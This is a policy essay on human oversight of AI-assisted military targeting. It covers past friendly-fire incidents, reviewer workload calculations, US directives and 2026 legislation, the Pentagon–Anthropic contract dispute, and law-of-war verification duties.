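
The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary gives the clearest account of the first shooting. On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute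 to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

Much of the fault lay in the system. Its software classified contacts by flight path, and its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover many types worldwide. The Tornado met those criteria as it descended towards its base. The lack of a reply seemed to confirm the classification, but the jet's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew operating the system had trained more to recognise threats than to spot false alarms, and poor communications gave them little of the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

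On 2 April a Patriot system misclassified an American F/A-18 over Iraq as a ballistic missile, and the missile it fired destroyed the jet and killed its pilot. This case and the Tornado shootdown both fit the usual description of automation bias, since the crews acted on a wrong classification. But the crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming straight at them and had no independent picture of the target. Another crew with the same screen, training and orders might well have done the same, so it is unfair to attribute their decision to simple inattention.

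### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air passenger jet took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship shot the jet down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board. According to the US Navy's inquiry, the captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

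The crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship's Aegis system, however, had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a code of the kind that airliners use. The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. That overstates what the system did. Aegis recorded accurate height and code data, from which someone could have inferred that the contact was probably an airliner, but it did not give the captain a verdict to overrule. The crew misread or misreported the data while expecting an attack.

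The machine's data were therefore correct but poorly displayed. The large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched did not show altitude. To find out whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator in the middle of a gun battle had to compare successive numbers on a small display. An arrow showing whether each aircraft was climbing or descending might have helped more than advice to trust the computer.

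The crew that shot down the airliner could have held fire if they had trusted the machine more, while the crew that shot down the Tornado could have done so if they had trusted it less. Both crews needed a quick way to check their beliefs against a second source.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The 18th Airborne Corps, an American headquarters, used the Maven Smart System in exercises. The best-known claim about Project Maven's efficiency is that the corps, with 20 people, performed about as well as the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which needed more than 2,000 support staff. Kahn and colleagues report this claim, citing a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

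They also say that Maven reduced the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. This may be the staffing comparison restated as a time saving, since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100. But a smaller staff doesn't necessarily mean faster targeting, because 20 people could take just as long over each target as 2,000, or much less time.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because the 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps was in an exercise, where the organisers control the targets and mistakes kill nobody. The 2,000 are described as support staff, and it is unclear whether the 20 include everyone who supports Maven, such as engineers and the people who label its training images. Kahn and colleagues give no error rate for either group. The claim is good evidence that software can do much of the work of gathering and passing on information, but weak evidence of how well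 20 people can judge what the software finds.

### AI and the pace of strikes in Iran

The war against Iran that began in February 2026 has been the largest test of these tools. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting by Bloomberg's Katrina Manson that US Central Command used Maven extensively to speed up targeting. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly arrived in minutes. Kahn and colleagues consider AI a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short time.

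The reported opening rate of nearly 900 strikes in 12 hours is about 75 an hour. Planners may have prepared many of the targets months earlier and approved them before the first aircraft took off, so commanders were not necessarily approving 75 new targets an hour. To judge the reviews, an outsider would need to know more than the strike rate, including how many targets AI had proposed, when a person last checked each one, how long the check took and how many proposals reviewers rejected.

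Lawmakers have begun to press for answers about the military's use of AI, particularly after the deadly strike on a school in Minab. Briseño (2026), in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*, reports that Democratic members of Congress wrote to defence officials in September, concerned that the Pentagon had put AI adoption ahead of effective governance and that this might have led to faulty operations. Their letter does not establish that AI caused any particular error.

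### Minutes per recommendation

Even an alert and sceptical reviewer needs time. If 60 recommendations arrive each hour and a headquarters has three people to review them, they have 180 working minutes between them, or at most three minutes per recommendation on average. Breaks, phone calls and requests for a second opinion reduce that time.

If a proper review takes ten minutes, 60 recommendations require 600 minutes of work an hour. The general rule for avoiding a growing queue is:

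**Number of reviewers > recommendations per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60**

More than ten reviewers are needed here. Ten would keep up only if recommendations arrived at regular intervals and every review took exactly ten minutes, but real recommendations arrive in bursts and some take longer to review than others. The waiting times below come from a standard queueing model with random arrivals and review times that vary around an average of ten minutes.

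| Reviewers on duty | What happens to the queue |
|---|---|
| 3 | It grows by 42 recommendations an hour |
| 10 | It tends to keep growing, because there is no spare time to clear a burst |
| 11 | The average wait before a review starts is about 7 minutes |
| 12 | The average wait is about 2 minutes |
| 13 | The average wait is about 1 minute |

With three reviewers, 252 recommendations would be waiting after six hours, and a new one would wait 14 hours for review. Well before then, the reviewers would probably start spending less time on each recommendation, without anyone ordering them to. The headquarters would need 36 reviewers to keep 12 on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts.

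The same calculation applies to everyone who has to approve a strike. If a dozen analysts share the 60 recommendations but a single legal adviser must review them all, the adviser has one minute for each. Adding analysts would only lengthen the adviser's queue.

Manson gives a figure of 5,000 targets a day for Maven with language models. If a small staff of 20 each spent a full eight-hour shift only reviewing targets, they would have less than two minutes for each one. Ten-minute reviews would keep about 35 people busy around the clock. The true reviewing load could be much lower, because Maven may process many targets that nobody proposes to strike.

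A headquarters can also vary the length of the review. Each hour, three reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of the ten most dangerous recommendations and one minute on each of the other 50, which would take 150 of their 180 minutes. If the software chooses the ten using its own confidence scores and casualty estimates, the mistakes with the highest confidence scores will get the shortest reviews. Filling a few of the ten places at random would give reviewers some chance of finding these mistakes.

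If adding reviewers and shortening reviews are both unacceptable, the commander has to limit the number of recommendations. The software can keep finding targets, but the headquarters accepts only as many recommendations as its staff can examine, and the rest wait or expire. With three reviewers and ten-minute reviews, the limit is below 18 an hour.

### What an approval button proves

On 16 September 2026, Congress heard testimony on the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI, at a hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, partly because an approval button does not demonstrate control.

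A record of 60 approvals in an hour shows that someone clicked 60 times, but not whether that person saw the original image, had time to study it or could have refused without having to justify the delay to a superior. A reviewer's rejection rate is also hard to interpret, because someone who approves 98% of recommendations may be careless or may be working with a system that is right 98% of the time.

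Exercises can test reviewers by including recommendations that are known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they approve 18 out of 20 planted errors, human approval is adding almost nothing. The practice might also keep reviewers alert, which matters because a good system's rare mistakes can be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

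Supporters of faster tools reasonably argue that software that takes over clerical work can leave people more time for judgement. Suppose a staff officer used to spend 50 minutes assembling a target file and ten minutes judging it, and software cuts the assembly to five minutes. The officer could then spend 55 minutes judging each target, or keep the ten-minute review and handle four targets an hour instead of one. Which happens depends on how many targets the commander demands.

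Shereshevsky gives a reason to expect forces to often choose more targets. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require a force to attack all of them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find and strike more. He and Yuval Shany argue that AI weakens this practical restraint, especially when the two sides are deeply hostile. Their argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether an army without the software would cause much less destruction in an intense urban war.

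The reply is therefore correct about what the tools make possible, but a force that relies on this argument should be able to show how it used the time saved. It could compare the median minutes of human review per strike before and after introducing the software. If reviews have become shorter while strikes have multiplied, the force has used that time to handle more targets.

### A five-second legal minimum

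One proposal would set a statutory minimum of five seconds for autonomous lethal engagement. Engineers can build a fixed minimum into the software, investigators can check it in the logs, and it could stop a fault from setting off a chain of launches before anyone reacts.

A five-second minimum for each review is far too short to guarantee judgement. At that pace, three reviewers could approve 2,160 engagements an hour. Participants in the aircraft experiments had more than five seconds just to compare three features of a picture. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and the captain of the Vincennes had more than three minutes, yet both fired on the wrong aircraft.

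A five-second delay could be too long for some defensive weapons. If a ship first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, travelling at a kilometre a second, the delay uses up five of the 25 seconds available to stop it. A law that required the same delay for missile defence and attacks on vehicles would endanger ships' crews and do little to protect civilians from the vehicle attacks.

A delay also has no value unless someone can use it. An autonomous weapon that has lost its radio link could wait five seconds and then fire without anyone having seen the target. The law would have to require that a person receive the evidence during the delay and have a working way to stop the attack. It would also have to specify whether the minimum delay applies to each target or to a whole salvo, since an operator who gets five seconds for 20 targets has a quarter of a second for each.

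The minimum review time could also become normal practice. A commander under pressure could defend a six-second review as lawful, even for a building that needed an hour of review. Lawmakers who want a minimum would do better to exempt the interception of incoming weapons and set much longer minimums for attacks on people, buildings and vehicles, based on how long reviewers need to catch planted errors. For example, a force would have grounds to require four minutes if reviewers caught most errors in that time but few in one minute.

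## Official rules on human judgement

The main American policy on human judgement in the use of force is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires that anyone who commands or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no minimum time for a review. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and the 2023 edition left its core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

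Most of the requirements concern design and testing. Developers must give trained operators controls they can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or request further input from the operator.

The duties of the person who decides take up much less of the text. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise that judgement. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate levels".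 The directive also doesn't specify how long a duty officer should spend on each target.

### No rule that a human must be in the loop

A system has a "human in the loop" if it waits for a person to approve each action. Even senior American officers have believed that Pentagon policy requires this. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published in 2022, quotes him and says that neither the directive nor any other Pentagon policy required a human in the loop.

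The misunderstanding can do harm. A colonel who thinks the rules forbid automatic defences may not develop one that would save lives, and legislators may think the public has a protection that doesn't exist. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing a practice, which the Pentagon could change without amending the directive.

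### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

The directive's strictest requirement is the senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition instead of the under secretary for research and engineering.

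Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

| System | Is a senior review necessary? |
|---|---|
| A drone that searches for vehicles and attacks them without further human action | Yes |
| A guided missile that attacks only a target a person has selected | No |
| A ship's defences that intercept incoming missiles automatically under an operator's supervision | No |
| A supervised system that defends a deployed drone or uncrewed vessel against enemy equipment | No |
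| A non-lethal system, such as a jammer, that acts against equipment without physical force | No |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer | The directive does not apply |

The exemptions for defensive weapons apply only when the weapons target equipment, so a gun that guarded a base by selecting and shooting people would need the review. Theatre commanders also need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

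CSIS wrote in 2022 that no Pentagon organisation had tried to get a weapon through the review, and took this as proof of its rigour. Another possible explanation is that developers kept their weapons within the exemptions, for instance by having a person select each target. Without any attempts, there is no evidence that the review can distinguish safe weapons from dangerous ones.

CSIS also asked whether developers would need a new review each time they retrained a weapon's AI model. The 2023 edition requires one if the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, so someone still has to decide whether a model retrained on last month's images differs that much from its predecessor.

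The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive or its successor, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice can have a classified annex. This requirement doesn't delay the weapon's use, and at the pace of the opening strikes on Iran, a force could use a weapon thousands of times in 30 days.

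### Why most decision-support systems fall outside

The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", so it appears not to cover a platform such as Maven, which finds and ranks targets but does not fire weapons. The boundary is less clear when similar software is part of a weapon. The 2012 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon included functions such as cueing targets to operators and prioritising them, provided that a person selected the targets. A weapon that met this definition would still not need a senior review.

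Under the directive, before a drone can choose the rocket launcher near the warehouse by itself, senior officials must have approved that type of drone twice, and its developers must have proved that it works against an enemy using countermeasures. The directive requires neither the senior review nor the same proof for Maven if it chooses the launcher and an officer clicks "approve" after five seconds.

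Other policies do cover such software, but they are weaker. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI, which call for its personnel to use appropriate judgement and care. In 2021 it issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies, examined how well developers follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said of the tenets, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day."

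The GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. The projects included tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to reliably estimate a rate for the whole department, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The Pentagon authorised ten posts in 2023 for the office that helps teach developers about the guidelines, but only three were filled as of February 2026.

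The rules for buying software have a similar gap. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an invented AI programme and an invented conventional one through the planning phase of the Pentagon's main route for acquiring software. At each step they checked whether official guidance gave the programme office explicit, partial or no support. The guidance covered general cybersecurity and staged delivery well, but gave weak or no direction on training data, when to retrain a model and what to do if performance declined. Controls for human oversight were scattered across supplementary documents instead of built into the procedures and paperwork that programme offices use.

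As a result, two offices buying similar targeting tools could reach different conclusions about what a reviewer needs to see. The study was based on documents, so it can't show how often this happens or whether experienced staff fill the gaps themselves.

A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 explicitly requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Directive 3000.09 has no equivalent requirement for each AI-recommended strike.

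### What changed in 2026

The year's changes began in January, when the Pentagon announced in a memo that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. No American law bans autonomous weapons in general, so that standard leaves most limits to Pentagon policy.

In April the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg read the revision and described it in June in a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

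These passages support Wondrasek's reading more strongly than the short phrase he quoted does. The doctrine describes a future move away from human initiation, and "completely autonomous systems" means more than software that redirects a camera. But the chapter is about the future, and "may require" doesn't authorise anyone to use such a system now. A weapon that selected its own targets would still need approval under Directive 3000.09 unless it was exempt or had a waiver.

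The doctrine also warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them, so commanders have no measure of how much reliance on AI is too much.

One passage suggests that AI could corroborate a target by comparing data from several platforms. That would help only if the platforms had observed the target independently.

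President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also calls for reliable and controllable AI, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It doesn't mention human judgement or specify whether a person must be able to act before a strike or only after it.

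EPIC, an American civil-liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum supports constitutional rights in words only. The White House says that earlier administrations' bureaucracy slowed the adoption of AI and that rigorous oversight will continue. For strike decisions, the updated directive will be a better test of that promise of oversight than the memorandum's general language.

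Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the timetable, calling it "compressed", according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into attacking friendly troops or civilians. This is a more serious version of the decoy problem, because an enemy who knows which signature a weapon targets might place it near a school.

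The deadline passed on 3 September. There was no public sign of an updated directive by 4 December, so the 2023 edition remains the latest one known. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new headquarters for drones and other uncrewed systems is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Army guidance from October, summarised by the National Law Review, calls for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal 2028. Developers have to start work on these weapons without knowing what the revised directive will require.

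### Bills in Congress

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" into law. If the bill is enacted, Hegseth could not rewrite that wording himself, as he can with a directive.

According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, receive adequate data from it, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. The bill would make the existing senior review a legal requirement and prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

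These conditions are more useful to a commander than the word "appropriate" because a tester can check whether a stop button works. However, they set no minimum time for a review. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to confirm that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House committee's version would extend the limits on autonomous weapons to decision-support systems used for mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Members were concerned about AI-generated target lists and operational plans. The rule could cover software like Maven, depending on how the final text defined target selection.

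Neither version had become law by mid-November. The House passed its bill on 22 July, by 216 votes to 212 according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), or 219 to 206 according to MeriTalk. A Senate vote to begin considering the committee's bill had failed eight days earlier. Staff from the two chambers started negotiating in September, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) forecast no vote on a compromise before December.

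The main disputes it lists, including total spending and the war with Iran, don't concern AI oversight, so the AI provisions could survive easily, or negotiators could drop them in exchange for something else. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the committee. He co-wrote the bill on which the Senate provisions are largely based, and as chair he could bring those provisions back.

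### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Suppliers can also set rules on human judgement through their contracts. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon had safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. After Hegseth's January order, the Pentagon sought to remove these safeguards, and Anthropic refused. In February and March, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic.

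An unsigned report on PureSource News says that the administration cancelled all federal contracts with Anthropic, calling the company a supply-chain risk, and that Anthropic challenged this in two lawsuits. It also says that the administration made an exception to let the National Security Agency use one of the company's models. In June, Bloomberg still described Anthropic as supplying the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran, so the break was not immediate or complete.

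Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. A developer's view on reliability deserves weight because it has tested the model and may know of failures that a buyer doesn't. The claim that people should make the final decision is also a judgement about how wars should be fought, and a software company has no special authority on that.

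The Pentagon holds that it should be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. NSPM-11 supports this by directing agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or disable or change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Elected leaders and military commanders answer for the conduct of a war, and a supplier that switched off a system during a battle could get soldiers killed.

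That danger is a strong argument against letting a supplier interfere with a system already in use, but a weaker one against a limit both sides agreed to before the sale, because the Pentagon knows about the limit and can buy a different product for the excluded task. Anthropic's case also has a weakness, since a contract protects the public only while the government needs that supplier. If a competitor sells a similar model without the restriction, the government may still go ahead with the weapon.

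The courts can decide whether the government treated Anthropic lawfully, but they are unlikely to decide how reliable a model must be before it may choose targets. That remains a question for Congress and the Pentagon.

### Britain, NATO, China and the UN talks

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American wording, this lets the amount of involvement vary. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Britain might let AI choose targets in war, according to one line in a Russian news item, 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*. The line doesn't specify which weapons or targets. If the report is right, the change may be less of a break with policy than it sounds, because human involvement could mean setting the area and target type in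 advance.

NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They leave rules of engagement to each member, so two allies could accept the principles and still disagree about whether an officer must approve each strike.

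China has supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition is narrow. In a paper submitted to the UN talks in 2018, it listed five characteristics of such weapons, including that people cannot stop them once they have started. An attack drone with a working off switch would not have that characteristic, even if it chose every target itself. In a second paper, in 2022, China distinguished unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones that remain under human control. It can therefore support a ban without giving up most of the weapons that armed forces are likely to want.

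Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 at UN talks in Geneva, held under a treaty on conventional weapons. They decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. They were due to take their work to a review conference in November 2026. The UN General Assembly doesn't need consensus, but its resolutions don't bind states. In December 2024 it voted by 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among those opposed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, describing them as "morally repugnant".

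The talks have focused on weapons, so even a strong treaty might not cover a system like Lavender, where software marks a person as a target and an officer approves the strike.

### "Appropriate" judgement or "meaningful" control

Many campaigners want a treaty to require "meaningful human control". The term has no agreed definition either, but its supporters generally mean that a person understands the system and the situation, can limit where and when it attacks, and can intervene. The two standards can give different answers in the same case:

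| Case | Appropriate human judgement | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| A ship automatically intercepts missiles under rules its crew has set | Probably satisfied | Satisfied if the crew understands the rules and can stop the system |
| A drone without a radio link searches a town for launchers for six hours | Possible, if senior officials have approved the weapon | Probably not satisfied, because nobody can respond if civilians arrive |
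| An officer approves 60 recommendations an hour, seeing only a list | The directive does not cover the software | Probably not satisfied, because the officer can't judge each target |

Supporters of the American wording argue that people can exercise good judgement before a weapon fires, as when a captain sets a ship's defensive rules. They also argue that requiring human approval of every shot could leave the ship defenceless. The flexible wording also lets a force change its practice as the technology improves, without renegotiating a treaty.

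The rule's weakness is that a commander can call almost any level of judgement appropriate, including no judgement about the individual target. An investigator trying to show that someone broke the rule would have little to measure the conduct against.

Meaningful control sets a minimum for what the person knows and can do, so it can apply to decision-support systems as well as weapons. Critics say that "meaningful" is as vague as "appropriate", and that a government could call a five-second approval meaningful. A strict version might also forbid a weapon that would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. Compliance would be hard to verify, since the wreckage of a drone doesn't show whether its operator could have stopped it.

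The better wording, like a minimum review time, depends on the target. Flexible wording suits intercepting missiles, and a firm minimum suits attacks on people, buildings and vehicles. A force could write that minimum without settling on an adjective. It could set a review time and require that the reviewer see the original evidence and be able to reject the strike without a superior's permission.

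## Legal checks before a strike

The law of war requires certain checks before every attack, however much time a force allows for review. The most detailed treaty on the subject is Additional Protocol I, which governments added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its duties as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. Military objectives are objects that contribute effectively to the enemy's military action and whose destruction would bring a definite advantage. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The duty to take precautions requires a force to verify its targets,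 choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

### "Everything feasible" to verify a target

Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the governments negotiating the text rejected an absolute duty to identify targets correctly because they considered it unrealistic. A force can therefore make an honest mistake without breaking the rule. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the danger to a reconnaissance team and the other demands on a force's drones.

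Switzerland and Austria argued at the time that only senior headquarters could realistically carry this duty. Most states now take a broader view. Britain's military manual applies it to everyone from a commander-in-chief to a lone soldier who decides to open fire, provided they have some discretion over the attack. A division commander who approves a strike on a rocket launcher and a drone crew that can choose whether to release the weapon both have the duty.

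Under the Protocol, a person "shall be considered to be a civilian" if there is doubt about whether they are one. A similar presumption protects buildings such as houses and schools. The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. An ICRC commentary called for more information even if the doubt is slight, but many lawyers reject that standard as unrealistic. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. In the earlier example, 48% of the detector's flags marked real targets, so a flag alone would fail Norway's test. Among flags that passed an independent check, the share was 89%, so a flag confirmed this way would meet the test.

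The Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in July 2023, requires a good-faith belief that the target is lawful and rules out attacks based on "mere speculation". Being a man of military age does not by itself make someone a target. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the army needs "most thoroughly verified" information about a civilian's identity and activity before attacking them for taking part in hostilities. The 20-second check reported for Lavender would not satisfy either standard on its own.

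A weakness of the American test is that an honest belief can rest on a bad score. The manual partly makes up for this by listing a review of the information's accuracy and reliability as its first feasible precaution.

AI can help with verification by searching more images than analysts could, comparing reports and flagging contradictions. But a person has to judge what the facts mean, because a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a police officer or a shopkeeper guarding his property. The ICRC warns that biased systems could put people who carry weapons legitimately at greater risk.

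### Who verifies the launcher?

Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the staff assessed. He calls the last task individuation. His paper is about autonomous weapons, but the same duty applies when software recommends a target and an officer decides. If a brigade's detector flags the launcher near the warehouse, the work might be divided like this:

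| Task | Question about the launcher | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | What do the video, radio intercepts and no-strike list show? | Sensors and software collect it, and an analyst decides whether to look for more |
| Assessing reliability | How often is the detector right about half-covered vehicles in this district? | Software supplies a score, and the analyst compares it with the image and the detector's record |
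| Legal characterisation | Is this a military objective, and does any rule protect it? | The legal adviser advises and the commander decides |
| Individuation | Is the weapon aimed at the vehicle that the staff assessed? | Software tracks the vehicle, and the drone crew confirms it before firing |

Individuation is easy to overlook. As Sari points out, classifying rocket launchers as military objectives doesn't prove that a particular vehicle is a launcher rather than a lorry. A correct identification can also be lost during tracking. If the launcher drives under a bridge and a lorry comes out the other side, tracking software may transfer the label to the lorry. A strike could then kill the lorry driver even if the staff had completed the first three tasks perfectly.

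An international tribunal also looked for evidence about the specific target when it judged the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town. The judges found no credible intelligence that enemy forces were inside the walls, and asserting that they might have been was not enough.

The evidence for a target has to stay current until the attack. Danish and Norwegian military manuals require forces to keep reassessing a target after it goes on an approved list. This matters more when AI helps a force build a long list of targets. For example, a headquarters that approved 1,000 buildings last month would have to check each one again before striking it.

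### Can a machine do all four tasks?

An autonomous weapon does more of this work. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles an area looking for radar signals that match its library of enemy air defences, then dives onto the transmitter. People decide before launch that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets, but the munition detects a signal, assesses the match and selects the particular radar to attack.

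In Sari's account, the ICRC holds that only people may make legal assessments, so before activating a weapon that selects its own targets, they must assess the legality of every strike it might carry out. He replies that nobody can verify a particular target before the weapon has found it. If the law reserved all legal assessment for people, every such weapon would be illegal, which the ICRC does not claim. Sari concludes that a machine may perform all four tasks if it is reliable enough and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

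He is right about the timing, but the disagreement matters little in practice when a weapon searches a small patch of sea for an hour, because its user can predict nearly everything it might find. It matters more in a town, where the user can predict far less.

Sari's argument implies more human work when militaries use decision-support systems. He accepts that if people can feasibly verify a target more reliably than a machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part. A tool like Maven already has a person at the screen, so a headquarters that accepts more recommendations than its staff can verify will struggle to argue that verification was not feasible, unless the targets were about to fire or move.

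### Weighing civilian harm

Software can estimate how many civilians a strike would harm, but it cannot settle how much harm the military advantage justifies. Suppose it estimates that a strike on a rocket launcher would kill three civilians. That might be proportionate if the launcher is about to fire on a crowded barracks, and excessive if it has run out of rockets. A casualty cut-off only determines who decides whether the expected harm is justified.

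The Asser Institute (2023), a Dutch research centre for international law, describes work by Taylor Woodcock, who concluded that decision-support systems could not make the contextual and value judgements that proportionality requires. Newer language models can write a plausible argument about whether expected harm is excessive, and a commander could use them to find considerations the staff had missed. But the weight given to civilian lives would still be a choice that the commander has to be able to defend.

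Staff have to verify that the target is a military objective before they weigh the harm to civilians. The proportionality rule compares that harm with the military advantage of the strike. If the "launcher" is really a lorry delivering food, hitting it brings no military advantage, so there is nothing to weigh the harm against.

### Reducing harm and stopping an attack

Attackers must also choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least reduce it, as far as feasible. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Software is well suited to these comparisons because it can test dozens of combinations of weapon, angle and hour. It might show, for example, that waiting until noon to strike a warehouse would endanger fewer people in the flats next door. But a program that ranks options only by speed and fuel may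 put the option most dangerous to civilians first. A person has to decide which factors the ranking should include and whether the force can wait.

Under the Protocol, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, has special protection, or cannot be hit without excessive civilian harm. Software can monitor a live feed and raise an alarm if people approach, but it detects only what it was designed to detect. The Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, but a school bus parked beside the radar would not change the signal, so that safeguard would not stop the attack.

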